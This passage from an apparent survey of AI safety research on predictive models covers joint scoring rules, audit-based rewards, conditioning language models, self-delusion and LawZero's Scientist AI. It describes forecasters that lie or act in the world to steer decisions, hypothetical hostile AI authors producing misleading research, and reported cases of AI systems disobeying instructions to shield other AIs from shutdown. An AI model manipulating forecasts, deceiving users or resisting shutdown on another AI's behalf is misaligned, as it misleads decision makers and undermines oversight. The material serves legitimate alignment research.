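The proof relies on every forecaster having an expected score of zero in equilibrium. With two forecasters, this holds because their scores always add up to zero and either can guarantee itself zero by copying the other. If a lie led to the wrong choice, another forecaster could get an expected score above zero, as in the table, which would contradict the equilibrium result.

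Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only competitive rules of this kind can achieve the result. Developers are therefore unlikely to get such honest forecasts by accident.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson's longer account of the work, explains why differing beliefs can bring back the incentive to lie. Suppose forecaster B knows nothing and gives a 50% death rate for both options, so its squared error is always 0.25. Suppose also that the hospital averages the two forecasts. Hudson shows that averaging is also safe when both forecasters are well informed and the hospital's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. If A is honest, the averages are 35% with care and 70% without, so the hospital provides care and A scores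 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. If A claims that 95% die with care, that average rises to 72.5%, so the hospital withholds care and A scores 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

One possible remedy uses two copies of the same model, which have the same beliefs. But each copy must treat the other's forecast as fixed. If a copy reasons that the other will report whatever it reports, it will expect the difference to be zero for every forecast, and the score gives it no reason to be accurate. Hudson regards getting the copies to treat each other's forecasts as fixed as an open problem. After a long search, Hudson also doubts that any joint scoring rule can guarantee honesty when forecasters have private information. Repeated rounds of public forecasts might bring their beliefs together, but Hudson has not ruled out that forecasters would mislead each other in the early rounds.

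The forecasters must also be unable to affect the world except through their forecasts. In an example from a reader of Hudson's account, a forecaster bribes the favourite to leave an election and then predicts the other candidate's win, which its rivals failed to foresee. The joint score rewards the bribe because the changed outcome helps that forecaster more than its rivals. An assistant that can send emails or spend money would therefore need other safeguards.

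The guarantee also holds only in equilibrium. In the last row of the table, B is honest, but the hospital still withholds care because it acts on A's more favourable forecast. A mistake by one forecaster could have the same effect. Averaging the forecasts makes the decision less sensitive to a single bad one, but with three or more forecasters, a single honest one may be unable to move the average enough to correct the others. Hudson (2024), in a preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules*, shows that leaving each forecaster out of the average with a small probability fixes this problem.

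Forecasts for options that nobody takes can still be false. The decision maker can get honest forecasts for those options too by choosing at random, and Hudson's design needs to randomize only among options that seem acceptable. An earlier proposal for a single forecaster required giving every option, even a terrible one, some chance of being chosen.

### Forecasts that everyone reads

Conditional forecasts are harder to apply to the theatre appeal because donors respond to the published number. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* adapts the idea by publishing one forecaster's report and showing it to the others, who then forecast in secret.

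Under squared error, the secret forecaster does best by reporting the actual probability f(p) that results from the published forecast p. The uncertainty in the outcome affects both errors equally and cancels, which leaves the publisher with an expected score of

−(p − f(p))²

The publisher therefore does best at a fixed point, where its score is zero. Announcing certain success would lead to an 80% chance of success and a score of −0.04, while announcing the self-consistent 60% scores zero. In the bank run, 10%, 60% and 90% all score zero, so the publisher has no incentive to prefer or avoid the panic. Hudson calls this a second-best solution whose results could still be disastrous.

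The order of events also matters. Hudson proves that if the operators choose at random which forecast to publish, some responses f would give forecasters a reason to abandon a fixed point, unless that fixed point gives every outcome the same probability.

### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested joint scoring in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialized neural network set the true probability of each outcome. A simulated decision maker with randomly chosen preferences received forecasts for all eight actions and was more likely to take actions whose forecasts better matched its preferences.

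Another network learned to forecast with the log loss. Its updates took into account how its forecasts affected the decision, so ordinary training directly rewarded it for steering the decision maker. Hudson compared this with two kinds of joint scoring. One scored the network's forecast against an identical copy. The other randomly switched off some of the network's units to produce two slightly different forecasts, then scored them against each other.

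With ordinary training, the network became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker took. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Under both kinds of joint scoring, accuracy and results kept improving, and the differences from ordinary training were statistically significant.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer the decision and tried to train this out of them. Competition between two slightly different forecasts reduced steering faster and by more than removing the reward for it did. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the reward, which makes sense because the two methods produce nearly the same updates. Results were similar with squared error in place of log loss, with more than two forecasters, and after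 pretraining on historical data.

These experiments support the mechanism in a very small world where the researcher controlled every way a forecast could have an effect. They provide little evidence about how a capable model with its own goals would behave, and Hudson doubts that larger experiments on current models would settle that question. It is also unclear how to add joint scoring to pretraining, where predictions affect nothing. Hudson suggests mixing in tasks where the predictions influence simple AI decision makers, but a model might learn to avoid steering in those tasks without learning to avoid it elsewhere.

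### What people still choose under joint scoring

The decision maker compares the forecasts and chooses, so the designers do not have to write down everything they value, but they must decide which options to ask about. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecast can still influence what she orders there. More detailed options leave less for the forecast to influence but make the list longer. Hudson shows that people can search a long list by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, which takes ten comparisons for 1,024 options.

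The designers also have to choose which outcomes the forecasts describe. Joint scoring does not help if honest forecasts describe misleading pictures, as in Hubinger and colleagues' example of smiling people.

### Paying for honesty through audits

Chan proposes not scoring the forecast against the outcome at all. Adding a fine to a proper score only reduces exaggeration. If the forecaster instead receives a fixed payment k, less the expected cost of an audit, the reward is

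r = k − c · D(p̂, p)

Here p̂ is the reported probability, p is the true probability and c sets the size of the fine. D measures the distance between the two probabilities and is zero only when they match. The oracle earns nothing for making the outcome more predictable, so any fine above zero makes honesty its best choice. If the auditors of the theatre forecast treat 60% as correct and D is the squared distance, reporting 82% incurs a fine of about 0.05c with no offsetting gain.

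For a human expert, this amounts to a salary with a penalty for dishonesty. Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. A developer could subtract the penalty from the reward during training, but would need another estimate of p for at least some questions. The forecaster would then learn to match the auditors' estimates, including their errors. Chan also admits that a false forecast may look as plausible as the true one.

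The auditors must also decide what counts as the true probability. In Chan's election example, the favourite has an 80% chance of winning under a neutral forecast. His rule treats 80% as the honest report, but publishing it lowers the chance to about 69%. Chan notes that the forecaster cannot avoid influencing the outcome when every possible forecast changes it, and he leaves open which influence would be best for the user.

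## Using a predictor by conditioning it

Oracle designs change how developers score a forecaster, while Hubinger and colleagues keep the scoring the same and focus on what people ask it. They suppose that pretraining has produced a real predictor, one that predicts what the process that collected its training text would record, and they look for requests that would be both useful and safe.

Hubinger and colleagues mainly propose asking the model for the work of able people in good conditions. Someone with a hard research problem could give the model a document in which a strong team starts work on it, followed by the title page of the report the team publishes a year later. To predict the report well, the model has to work out roughly what the team would discover in that year. In a more modest version, the model predicts the work of a single researcher who has slept well and is in a good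 mood. They think a long run of one person's best days could already be very helpful.

### What a prompt selects

Hubinger and colleagues tried a small version of this on GPT-3.5, a post-trained OpenAI model. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists and described what one might involve. When they added "ARC Technical Report" (ARC is the Alignment Research Center), it began a report that claimed to present a full solution. Each result came from their first attempt. The added words made the model write a more ambitious kind of document, but this doesn't show that it was trying its best to solve the problem.

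To a predictor, a prompt is evidence about where a document came from. Let w stand for one possible set of circumstances behind the prompt, such as who wrote it, when and why. An ideal predictor averages over all of them:

P(continuation | prompt) = Σ P(continuation | prompt, w) · P(w | prompt), with the sum running over w

Hubinger and colleagues use this picture to reason about predictors and don't expect a network to carry out the calculation literally.

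A predictor's inferences from a prompt depend on the information it already has, and the user who wrote the prompt may not have intended them. If a document reports that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, while a model with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there was an earthquake.

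### Observations and facts

A user can condition the model on text, but not directly on a fact about the world. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional. In their example, a camera guards a diamond in a vault. The user can ask what follows if the camera shows the diamond, but the diamond may be gone, because a thief may have put a picture of it in front of the lens. Similarly, a user can ask a language model to continue a document that contains a proof or praises it, but not to continue from the fact that the proof is correct.

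More observations can help. Suppose one claimed proof in 10,000 is correct, and a referee approves 90% of correct proofs and 1% of faulty ones. After one favourable report, the chance that the proof is correct is only about 0.9%. After three independent favourable reports, it is about 98.6%. But the reports are independent only if real referees wrote them. If the file is a hoax or a short story, its author invented all three reports, and a fourth would add little evidence.

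Hubinger and colleagues suggest labelling the training text with its date and web address, so that a user can ask for a document from a reliable site rather than a parody of one. The labels are observations too, so developers would have to keep false ones out of the training text.

Labels might also help with requests about the future. When the researchers changed the dates on newspaper articles, GPT-3.5 often judged an article inauthentic if it was dated after 2022, though it had accepted the same article with an earlier date. The pattern was irregular, and the model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July. The researchers tentatively concluded that the model treated text about the future as fiction. A request for research from the next decade may therefore produce what someone today would make up.

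### Better work makes an AI author likelier

In 1990, a record of an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from human players, but by 2022, a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same change in other fields. The better the work a user asks for, the more likely it is that work of that quality came from an AI, and the more the predictor's output will resemble AI writing.

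Suppose that, before seeing how good a document is, a model gives odds of a million to one that its author is human. The user then asks for a document so good that a human author would produce it with probability 10⁻⁹ and an AI author with probability 10⁻². Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives:

- human author: 1 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁹
- AI author: 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸

The odds are now ten to one in favour of an AI author, a probability of about 91%. If the user had asked for something a human would produce with probability 10⁻⁴, the probability of an AI author would have been about 0.01%. Prior odds of a million to one against an AI author are also too high now that the web contains so much AI text. If the prior odds are a hundred to one, an AI author becomes as likely as a human one once an AI is a hundred times more likely than a human to produce the text.

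Imitating an AI author isn't always dangerous. For example, a predictor can harmlessly continue a chess game as a chess program would. Hubinger and colleagues worry about research, where an AI author with hostile aims could publish a "solution" designed to mislead whoever uses it. The predictor doesn't have to be superintelligent to imitate such an author. They compare it to a human researcher trying their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write, and nobody should trust that researcher's advice.

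The danger therefore depends on what fraction of plausible AI authors the model expects to be hostile. If it expects one in a thousand, the 91% above includes only about a 0.09% chance of a hostile author. If it expects most of them to be hostile, the request is very unsafe. Hubinger and colleagues point out that, as a result, the method works best if future AI systems were going to be safe anyway, and fails if they were not.

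### Ruling out the AI author

One remedy is to describe a world in which people could not have built powerful AI. The prompt could include news of a disaster that destroyed the chip factories, or even of a nuclear war that some safety researchers survived. These events don't have to be desirable, because the user needs only the research that the predicted survivors would write.

But news of a war cannot rule out a powerful AI that already existed and faked the news. Suppose the model gives a one-in-a-million chance that such an AI exists and would supply whatever observations the user asks for. The table shows how likely this explanation becomes as the request gets more demanding:

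| Chance that the requested text arises honestly | Chance that the hidden AI produced it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% |

Adding a war to the prompt moves the request down the table, because the war is unlikely too. The addition reduces the risk from an AI that someone might build next year but increases the risk from one that is already hiding. The table assumes that the hidden AI can anticipate every request and fake any observation, which Hubinger and colleagues admit is not fully true. They also note that the relevant probabilities are the model's estimates, which may differ greatly from the user's.

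They consider several other ways to keep the AI author unlikely:

- Developers could train only on old text, from a time when a hidden AI was much less plausible. This means giving up recent data, and the model might know too little to be useful.
- They could remove all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns never to predict any. A few missed documents would spoil the lesson, and an AI could still persuade people to write what it wants.
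- Users could divide a problem into parts and ask for a short piece of research on each. They could not safely feed the results into the next request, because a year of research that appears overnight is stranger than research that took a year. And if every request carried its own 1% risk of a hostile author, a hundred requests would be expected to include one.
- Users could ask for less. They could try a series of increasingly ambitious prompts and stop when the answers no longer improve, since asking for more than the model can do adds risk without any benefit.

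The last of these is the easiest to use, and it shows the limits of conditioning. Hubinger and colleagues don't think conditioning can safely produce work beyond what some group of people could have done. They hope work within that limit would be enough to make the next generation of systems safe.

### A model that predicts itself

A capable predictor that is generating text might recognize the text so far as its own. It would then be predicting what it will write next, and any prediction would be correct because it writes whatever it predicts.

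Although a good predictor's text should look real, Hubinger and colleagues argue that the predictor may still be able to tell that it was generated, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, a model may be able to verify the factors of a huge number without being able to find them. If a prompt is written as if it came from a future in which someone has factored the number, missing or wrong factors would show that it is fake.

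A similar problem arises if the model recognizes the prompt as a prompt. It could then continue with what the user would have written in a longer prompt, and never get to the answer.

Developers can try to keep the model from detecting that it is answering a prompt, but Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this will work for long. They would prefer a model that detects this and still predicts what would follow if the text really existed. Whether training produces such a model depends on how the network generalizes, which they cannot predict. They are not very worried, because a model that only predicts itself is useless and companies have a commercial reason to fix the problem. This seems right, since the assistants people use do answer questions, but it doesn't cover a model that answers well while predicting the wrong kind of author.

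### The hypothesis that the data come from a simulation

A predictor might account for every process that could have produced its data, including a simulation run by someone in the future as well as the physical copying of websites. Hubinger and colleagues call the resulting danger anthropic capture. If the predictor gives the simulation hypothesis enough weight, its predictions will include whatever the people or machines running the simulation might do next, and a future AI could run many simulations to influence those predictions.

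Unlikely prompts increase the risk that the predictor will treat the text as coming from a simulation. If a prompt describes a random number generator that happened to produce exactly the number the user needed, a simulation is a better explanation than luck. Hubinger and colleagues see no prompt that would rule out a simulation, because a simulation could contain any text the user supplies. Users can keep their requests ordinary, but they then lose much of the benefit of conditioning.

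The researchers would rather train a model that considers only physical sources. Training might produce such a model by default, since the simulation hypothesis doesn't improve predictions during training. But a network that learned a very general method of searching for explanations would consider that hypothesis too. They conclude that developers would probably have to examine the network's internals to know which kind they had trained.

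This argument is more speculative than the one about AI authors. It depends on the predictor reasoning carefully about the origin of all its data, and Hubinger and colleagues offer no experiment that shows a language model doing this. It is a reason for caution about systems that are much better at such reasoning than current language models.

### Forecasts inside the predicted world

In the theatre and bank examples, people read a forecast. Conditioning adds a complication, because the world the model predicts may contain people who consult predictors. To forecast a share price a year ahead, for instance, the model may have to predict what investors will do after reading its forecast. If it forecasts a fall, investors could respond by selling, which would cause the price to fall.

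People will refuse to carry out a plan if its forecast looks terrible, but this may offer little protection. The self-fulfilling forecasts that survive will look good to people, who are poor judges of the distant future. An individual may also have too much to lose by refusing. An investor who sees a forecast of a crash does best to sell, even if everyone would be better off if nobody did.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking a predictor what would happen if people had agreed to ignore its answer whenever a certain random number came up, and that number had come up. This borrows the idea of the counterfactual oracle. An oracle's operators actually draw the number, but a user who prompts a predictor can only supply a document in which someone says they drew it. The predictor may assign some probability to tampering. Even if nobody reads this model's answer, other systems might guess it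 and act on their guess.

Their alternative is to ask only about the past, which a new prediction cannot change. But the model may take its own existence as given, so that every history it generates leads to someone building it. Similar models may also exist in that history, and the model could treat their forecasts as copies of its own. A consequence-blind predictor would avoid much of this, but the researchers don't know how to train one reliably. They ultimately prefer requests about worlds without any powerful AI, which bring back the problem of the hidden AI.

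### Conditioning on an action and taking it

An accurate predictor can mislead someone who uses it to choose an action, even if there is no hidden AI in the world it predicts. Suppose half the patients with an illness have a severe form and half have a mild form. A drug raises the chance of recovery from 30% to 50% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. Doctors give the drug to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, and the records don't mention severity.

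| | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|
| What the records show | 58% | 70% |
| If doctors treated everyone the same way | 70% | 55% |

A predictor trained on these records will correctly give a patient a 58% chance of recovery after "the doctor prescribed the drug", because the prescription is evidence of severe illness. A user who compares the forecasts with and without the drug and picks the better one will therefore avoid a drug that helps everyone. She wanted to know what would happen if she intervened, but the forecast also reflects what a prescription implies about how ill the patient is.

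*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a different form of the mistake, in which a model treats its own outputs as evidence. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model is never told where the prize is before the expert chooses, but it learns that the chosen box always contains it.

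This predicts the expert perfectly. But when the model chooses, it picks a box at random, since the expert opened each box half the time, and then predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize. The true chance is 50%. The model makes this error because it treats its own random choice like the expert's choice, which carried information about the boxes.

The correct calculation removes the choice from the evidence. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the model observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are:

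- conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
- intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) means that someone set the action from outside, independently of θ. The term P(a | θ) drops out, so the model learns from the action's results but not from the fact that it took that action.

Ortega and colleagues then used a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and pulls each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The model treats its own pull as the expert's choice, which makes arm 3 six times as likely to be the best as any other given arm. The failure reduces that ratio to two. The model's confidence in arm 3 therefore rises from 20% to 33%, although a correct update would lower it to about 8%. Pulling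 arm 3 again and winning nothing would raise the model's confidence to 50%.

In three simulated runs of twenty pulls each, the conditioning model settled on a wrong arm twice, while the intervening model found the best arm every time. The runs illustrate the mathematics but are too few to measure how often the conditioning model fails.

In a language model, the hidden fact might be what a knowledgeable writer knew. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. When the customer corrects it, it agrees that the menu is tacos, but it returns to cheeseburgers when asked again. Its earlier sentence is in its input, and the chatbot treats it as evidence about the menu. The same could happen with the imagined research team. If the model happens to write that a certain method worked, it will continue as though a strong team had tested the method, even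 though the claim was a guess.

The proposed fix is to let the model act during training and have an expert show what they would have done at the same point. The training program then scores the probability the model gave to the expert's action. Recorded text is not enough, because it doesn't show what the expert would have done after the model chose differently. Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem. They also expect the mistake to be small when the input already reveals the hidden fact, so a long, specific prompt should reduce it.

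### Asking for a high score

Some developers put the goal directly into the condition. They take records of an agent's behaviour, label each with its return (the total reward the agent earned), and train a model to predict the actions given the label. They then give the model a high return and have it predict the actions that go with it. The best-known models of this kind are decision transformers. Their training is ordinary prediction, with no step that maximizes reward.

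A high return can come from luck. Suppose half the records show someone taking a contract that always pays 60, and half show someone buying a ticket that pays 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every record with a return of 100 shows a ticket purchase, so a model asked for 100 correctly predicts one. But acting on that prediction earns 10 on average, while a model asked for 60 will take the contract and earn 60. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) examines this kind of failure and notes that researchers had tested such methods mainly where actions have nearly certain results.

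Ortega and colleagues explain the failure the same way as the prize and frog examples. Choosing which return to request is an action, but the model treats the requested return as evidence about the world. According to *Dichotomy of Control* (2022), one earlier remedy groups similar records and labels each record with its group's average return. In the example, tickets would be labelled 10 and contracts 60, so requesting the higher return would work. *Dichotomy of Control* objects that the groups can still contain information about chance events that the model cannot reproduce. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) instead proposes estimating the best return that the recorded behaviour can support in each situation. Its guarantee holds only if the estimate is accurate and a small error in the requested return does not greatly change what the model does.

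Hubinger and colleagues like the control this gives, because a user can ask for a moderately high score and stay within what the model can do. But a careless user can also ask for a score far above any in the training data.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues applied the idea to pretraining. A reward model scored the training text for how well it fit human preferences. The researchers put a "good" marker before each sentence or line that scored above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest (*Aligning language models with human preferences*, 2024). The language model learned to predict both kinds of text. When generating text, the researchers started it with the "good" marker.

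Korbak and colleagues compared five training objectives on three tasks and found that conditional training gave the best trade-off between following preferences and keeping the model's abilities. The resulting models did as well on later tasks as ordinarily pretrained ones. Using feedback from the start also satisfied the preferences much better than introducing it only during fine-tuning.

The loss is still the log loss, but the "good" marker means only that the reward model passed the answer. Suppose 10% of the answers in a collection are correct, 30% are wrong but convincing, and 60% are obviously poor. The reward model passes 95% of the correct answers, 60% of the convincing ones and 5% of the poor ones. Among answers marked "good", only 31% are correct and 59% are wrong but convincing. A perfect predictor conditioned on the "good" marker will reproduce those proportions without any prediction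 error, since the misspecified objective is in the label.

### Whether assistants are still conditioned predictors

The proposal applies to assistants only if post-training leaves a predictor in place. The best theoretical case concerns RLHF with a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model's probabilities. Hubinger and colleagues draw on an earlier result by Korbak and others, which shows that the ideal outcome is

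P_new(x) ∝ P_base(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Here r(x) is the reward for text x and β is the strength of the penalty. The formula has the form of a Bayesian update, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Suppose the pretrained model writes a plain reply, with reward 0, 90% of the time and a helpful reply, with reward 1, 10% of the time. The probability of the helpful reply rises to 23% with β = 1 and to 86% with β = 0.25, and it approaches 100% as β approaches zero.

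Real training only approximates this. Hubinger and colleagues mention mode collapse, in which a model repeats one kind of high-reward answer where the ideal update would keep some variety. Even the ideal update may not condition on what the developers intended, because a model conditioned on "This is a very helpful AI" and one conditioned on "This is an AI pretending to be helpful" could get the same reward in training.

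Work from 2026 mostly supports the view that assistants reuse characters learned in pretraining, as the persona selection account proposes. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes post-training as shifting weight towards the assistant without removing the other characters. It interprets research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general, as showing that the model has another favoured character besides the assistant, usually called "evil".

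Some of the evidence comes from models' internal activity. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) trained probes to detect emotional content in that activity, and the probes worked as well on base models as on post-trained ones. Post-training rearranged the representations of emotional content but did not create them. *Story Imprinting* cites other work in which directions in internal activity linked to character traits appeared early in pretraining and could still be used to steer the model after post-training.

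These results show that post-training keeps and reuses much of what pretraining built. They are weaker evidence that the post-trained model is still a predictor. An agent that developed out of a predictor would probably keep the predictor's representations of emotion too, since it would need to understand people. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a view that fits strict conditioning less well, in which post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many people's characters. Conditioning can only change the relative probabilities of texts that the base model could already have written. An assistant assembled from fragments might value things that no single writer did and that nobody intended.

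Hubinger and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by looking for a prompt that makes the base model do whatever the post-trained model does. If researchers could always find such a prompt, and it also worked in new situations, the assistant would look like a conditioned predictor. Failing to find one would be harder to interpret, because they might have missed the right prompt. None of the 2026 studies described here reports this test. The conditioning picture is therefore a reasonable guide to an assistant's style and character, but much less reliable for systems that have had long reinforcement learning on tasks.

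### In what sense the prompt becomes the objective

A prompt need not give the network anything to pursue. It does determine which texts become likely, and a user who asks for a document in which a plan succeeds is selecting for success. The strength of that selection has a limit. If C is the condition and x is any text, then

P(x | C) ≤ P(x) / P(C)

If one document in a thousand meets a condition, conditioning on it can make any text at most a thousand times as likely as before. The probability of a harmful text could rise from one in a billion to one in a million. A system that maximizes a score has no such limit, and will output that same text if it scores highest.

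A conditioned predictor fills in the details a user forgets to mention with whatever usually goes with the rest of the document, whereas Russell's optimizers push them to extremes. For example, if someone with no meat in the house asks for a dinner recipe, the predictor will not suggest cooking the cat, because people who write recipes don't suggest that.

The protection weakens as the request becomes more demanding. In the example of the AI author, only about one document in 90 million met the condition. That was rare enough to make the AI the probable author, even though the initial odds against it were a million to one. Reinforcement learning with a weak penalty similarly removes the protection, because the reward can outweigh almost any improbability in the base model.

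The prompt is an objective in the sense that it puts the user's purpose into words. It is misspecified when the most likely text that fits those words is not what the user wanted. The prompt becomes more like one of Russell's objectives when the text describes someone pursuing a goal and software carries out what that character writes. The goal in the prompt then affects the world, whether or not the network has a goal of its own.

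Prompts are also much easier to change than training objectives. Training a large model takes a company months and a lot of money, so a few people can review its loss. Anyone with access can write a new prompt in a minute. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a member of a careful team who asks the model what share prices will be in the year he plans to retire, and gets an answer that a malign AI might have written.

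## Training a predictor so that its effects never count

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, wants to change what a model learns to predict, rather than prompt an ordinary text predictor more carefully. His nonprofit, LawZero, is working on a design called Scientist AI, which estimates whether statements about the world are true and has no goals for what people do with the estimates. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea without mathematics. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that the design would be safe.

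The developers first rewrite the training data to separate claims from facts. A model then learns to estimate how probable statements are, given those data, and its training never uses the effects of its published answers. An ordinary computer program, which LawZero calls the scaffold, surrounds the model and decides what to release.

### Why LawZero avoids predicting raw text

Fornasiere and colleagues see two problems with training on human writing. People write to persuade, entertain or coordinate, so a model that predicts their text also learns how people pursue goals through language. People also write things that are false, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and a good text predictor repeats them. If someone flooded the web with "the Earth is flat", ordinary pretraining would make the model assign that sentence a higher probability each time it appeared.

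Bengio thinks the first problem already affects today's assistants. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, he said that models pick up human drives such as self-preservation during pretraining. Wiblin was surprised that he stressed pretraining, since companies work hard afterwards to turn models into proactive agents. Bengio replied that he worries about both stages, and pointed to experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from shutdown. Seeking reward doesn't easily explain this behavior, but a person might do the same for another person.

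This evidence is suggestive, but the behaviour of a post-trained system cannot show which stage of training produced it. Fornasiere and colleagues also accept that a model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, though they add that developers can easily make it goal-directed with further training or with software that lets it act. They object to what the model learns to imitate from the text, so their complaint is compatible with the earlier finding that log loss on fixed text does not reward influence.

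### Keeping claims apart from facts

LawZero calls its rewriting of the data "epistemic contextualization". Every record becomes either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone actually ran, or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, which records that someone said something, with the source and date. If a Flat Earth website states that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the communication act records that the website stated this, which is true.

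Confirmed facts and claims are recorded in different syntax, so a user can later ask in the factual form whether the Earth is flat, and not just what someone would say about it. But the confirmed facts come mostly from mathematics, computing and science, and the data on politics or psychology consist almost entirely of claims.

When someone has claimed X, the developers require the model to treat "X is true" as part of a possible explanation for the claim. Whether X is true is a latent variable, a quantity the model has to infer because it isn't given. The model assigns a probability to "X is true" and to other possible explanations, such as the speaker's motives.

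Bengio and colleagues expect latent facts to be useful because one fact can explain many claims. Suppose ten people write that it rained in a certain town last night. Rain had a 50% chance, and each person had a 90% chance of writing this if it rained and a 10% chance if it didn't. A model that treats the ten claims as unrelated gives the whole set a probability of about 0.1%. A model that includes rain as a latent fact gives the set about 17%. The second model predicts the data far better, and it also gives rain a probability of almost 100%.

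However, the same calculation favours any cause that the ten people share. If they all copied one mistaken report, the copying would explain their agreement just as well as rain would. Bengio answers that an explanation must also fit all the other evidence available to the model. A shared false belief best explains why many people claim that the Earth is flat, because that explanation fits the rest of the evidence about the planet. This works when there is other evidence, but there may be little to distinguish a fact from a widely shared belief on a question such as what a politician privately intended. Bengio says that the model should then give a probability far from 0 and 1.

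Wiblin suggested that scholars in the humanities would be alarmed by a database of verified truths. Bengio replied that the facts mainly teach the model the factual syntax, and that a small share of errors would matter little. Machine-checked proofs and program outputs are also hard to dispute. But Bengio and colleagues assume that a model that learned the factual syntax from proofs will use it correctly for questions about people, which is an empirical question.

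### The predictor's target

The predictor, written Q, receives a statement y and a context x and returns a probability. Its target is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here Dₙ is the fixed dataset of n records. P₀ is the prior, which gives a probability to every possible causal model of the world before the data are taken into account. A typical prior would favour models with shorter descriptions. Pₙ is the posterior, obtained by updating P₀ on Dₙ. Training lowers an objective J that is zero if Q matches Pₙ on every question and positive otherwise.

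The right answer to "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" therefore depends only on the prior, the data and the question. Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest, meaning that they are calibrated and not influenced by any preference about their effects, though they can still be wrong.

Nobody can calculate Pₙ exactly, so a second component, the Explainer, generates a few statements relevant to the question. For a mathematical conjecture, these might form a sketch of a proof. Q estimates how likely the statements are to be true, and the system averages over several sets of them. In Fornasiere and colleagues' design, the Explainer does not need to be trustworthy, because only Q assigns probabilities.

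Bengio and colleagues argue that this design can keep a language model's abilities. One could recover next-token probabilities by querying Q on a statement that covers every continuation starting with a given token. They have not tested whether a model trained this way would match a language model.

### What the training rule forbids

LawZero calls its central condition consequence invariance. Nothing in the objective, the weight updates or the choice of checkpoints may favour or penalize a predictor for what happens once people see its answers. This covers effects that someone merely predicts or hopes for as well as real ones. The model may still learn to predict effects, including those of its own answers:

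| Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|
| Choosing a checkpoint by its fit to the fixed dataset | Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy after release |
| Asking what would happen if a newspaper printed a 90% forecast | Rewarding a forecast because the bank survived |
| Recording the effects of published answers for a later model to learn from | Feeding those effects back into the current training run |

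The rule excludes the trial in which developers published three theatre forecasts in separate villages and kept the most accurate. It permits population-based training only if the developers rank the copies on the fixed dataset.

Developers may find the rule hard to follow outside the training code. Bengio and colleagues say that the results of releasing one predictor must not shape the selection of future ones. If a company scrapped a predictor because its published forecasts had gone badly, then tried a different prior, it would be making that kind of selection by hand.

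There is also a formal version, which uses symmetry. Imagine swapping futures that the prior considers equally likely while leaving the past unchanged, and call the swap σ. If ν gives the probability that one training step turns one predictor into another, the training is consequence-invariant when

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

for every such swap. Here σQ is the predictor with the swapped futures in place of the originals. If training favoured predictors that brought about one of two equally likely futures, swapping those futures would change what it favoured, and the equation would fail. Bengio and colleagues prove that the target Pₙ itself treats such futures alike.

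They illustrate the idea with a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. Publishing any probability between 25% and 75% for a step to the right makes that the actual probability. Swapping left and right requires the predictor to treat a step right from +5 just as it treats a step left from −5. It can't drive the marker towards +10 from both sides, because it would have to drive it towards −10 in the same way.

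Bengio and colleagues note that the mirror test does not exclude a predictor that always pulls the marker towards zero. It would also pass a predictor that always gave a 75% chance to a step away from zero, which would make almost every step easier to predict. This symmetry therefore does not rule out a preference for predictability. Other symmetries might, but Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how many there are in realistic cases. They also say the formal condition is hard to check from a model's behaviour, and they leave its exact relation to the plain-language rule for future work.

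### Publishing a forecast as an action

Training on old text doesn't settle whether a predictor should account for the effect of its own forecast. Scientist AI avoids this ambiguity by including the forecast in the question. For example, the scaffold can query the probability that the theatre appeal succeeds if the newspaper prints a given number. The answer is 52.5% if the newspaper prints 45%, and 60% if it prints 60%. Each question has one correct answer because it treats the published number as set from outside, as in the do(a) notation of Ortega and colleagues.

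The scaffold then looks for a number q that satisfies

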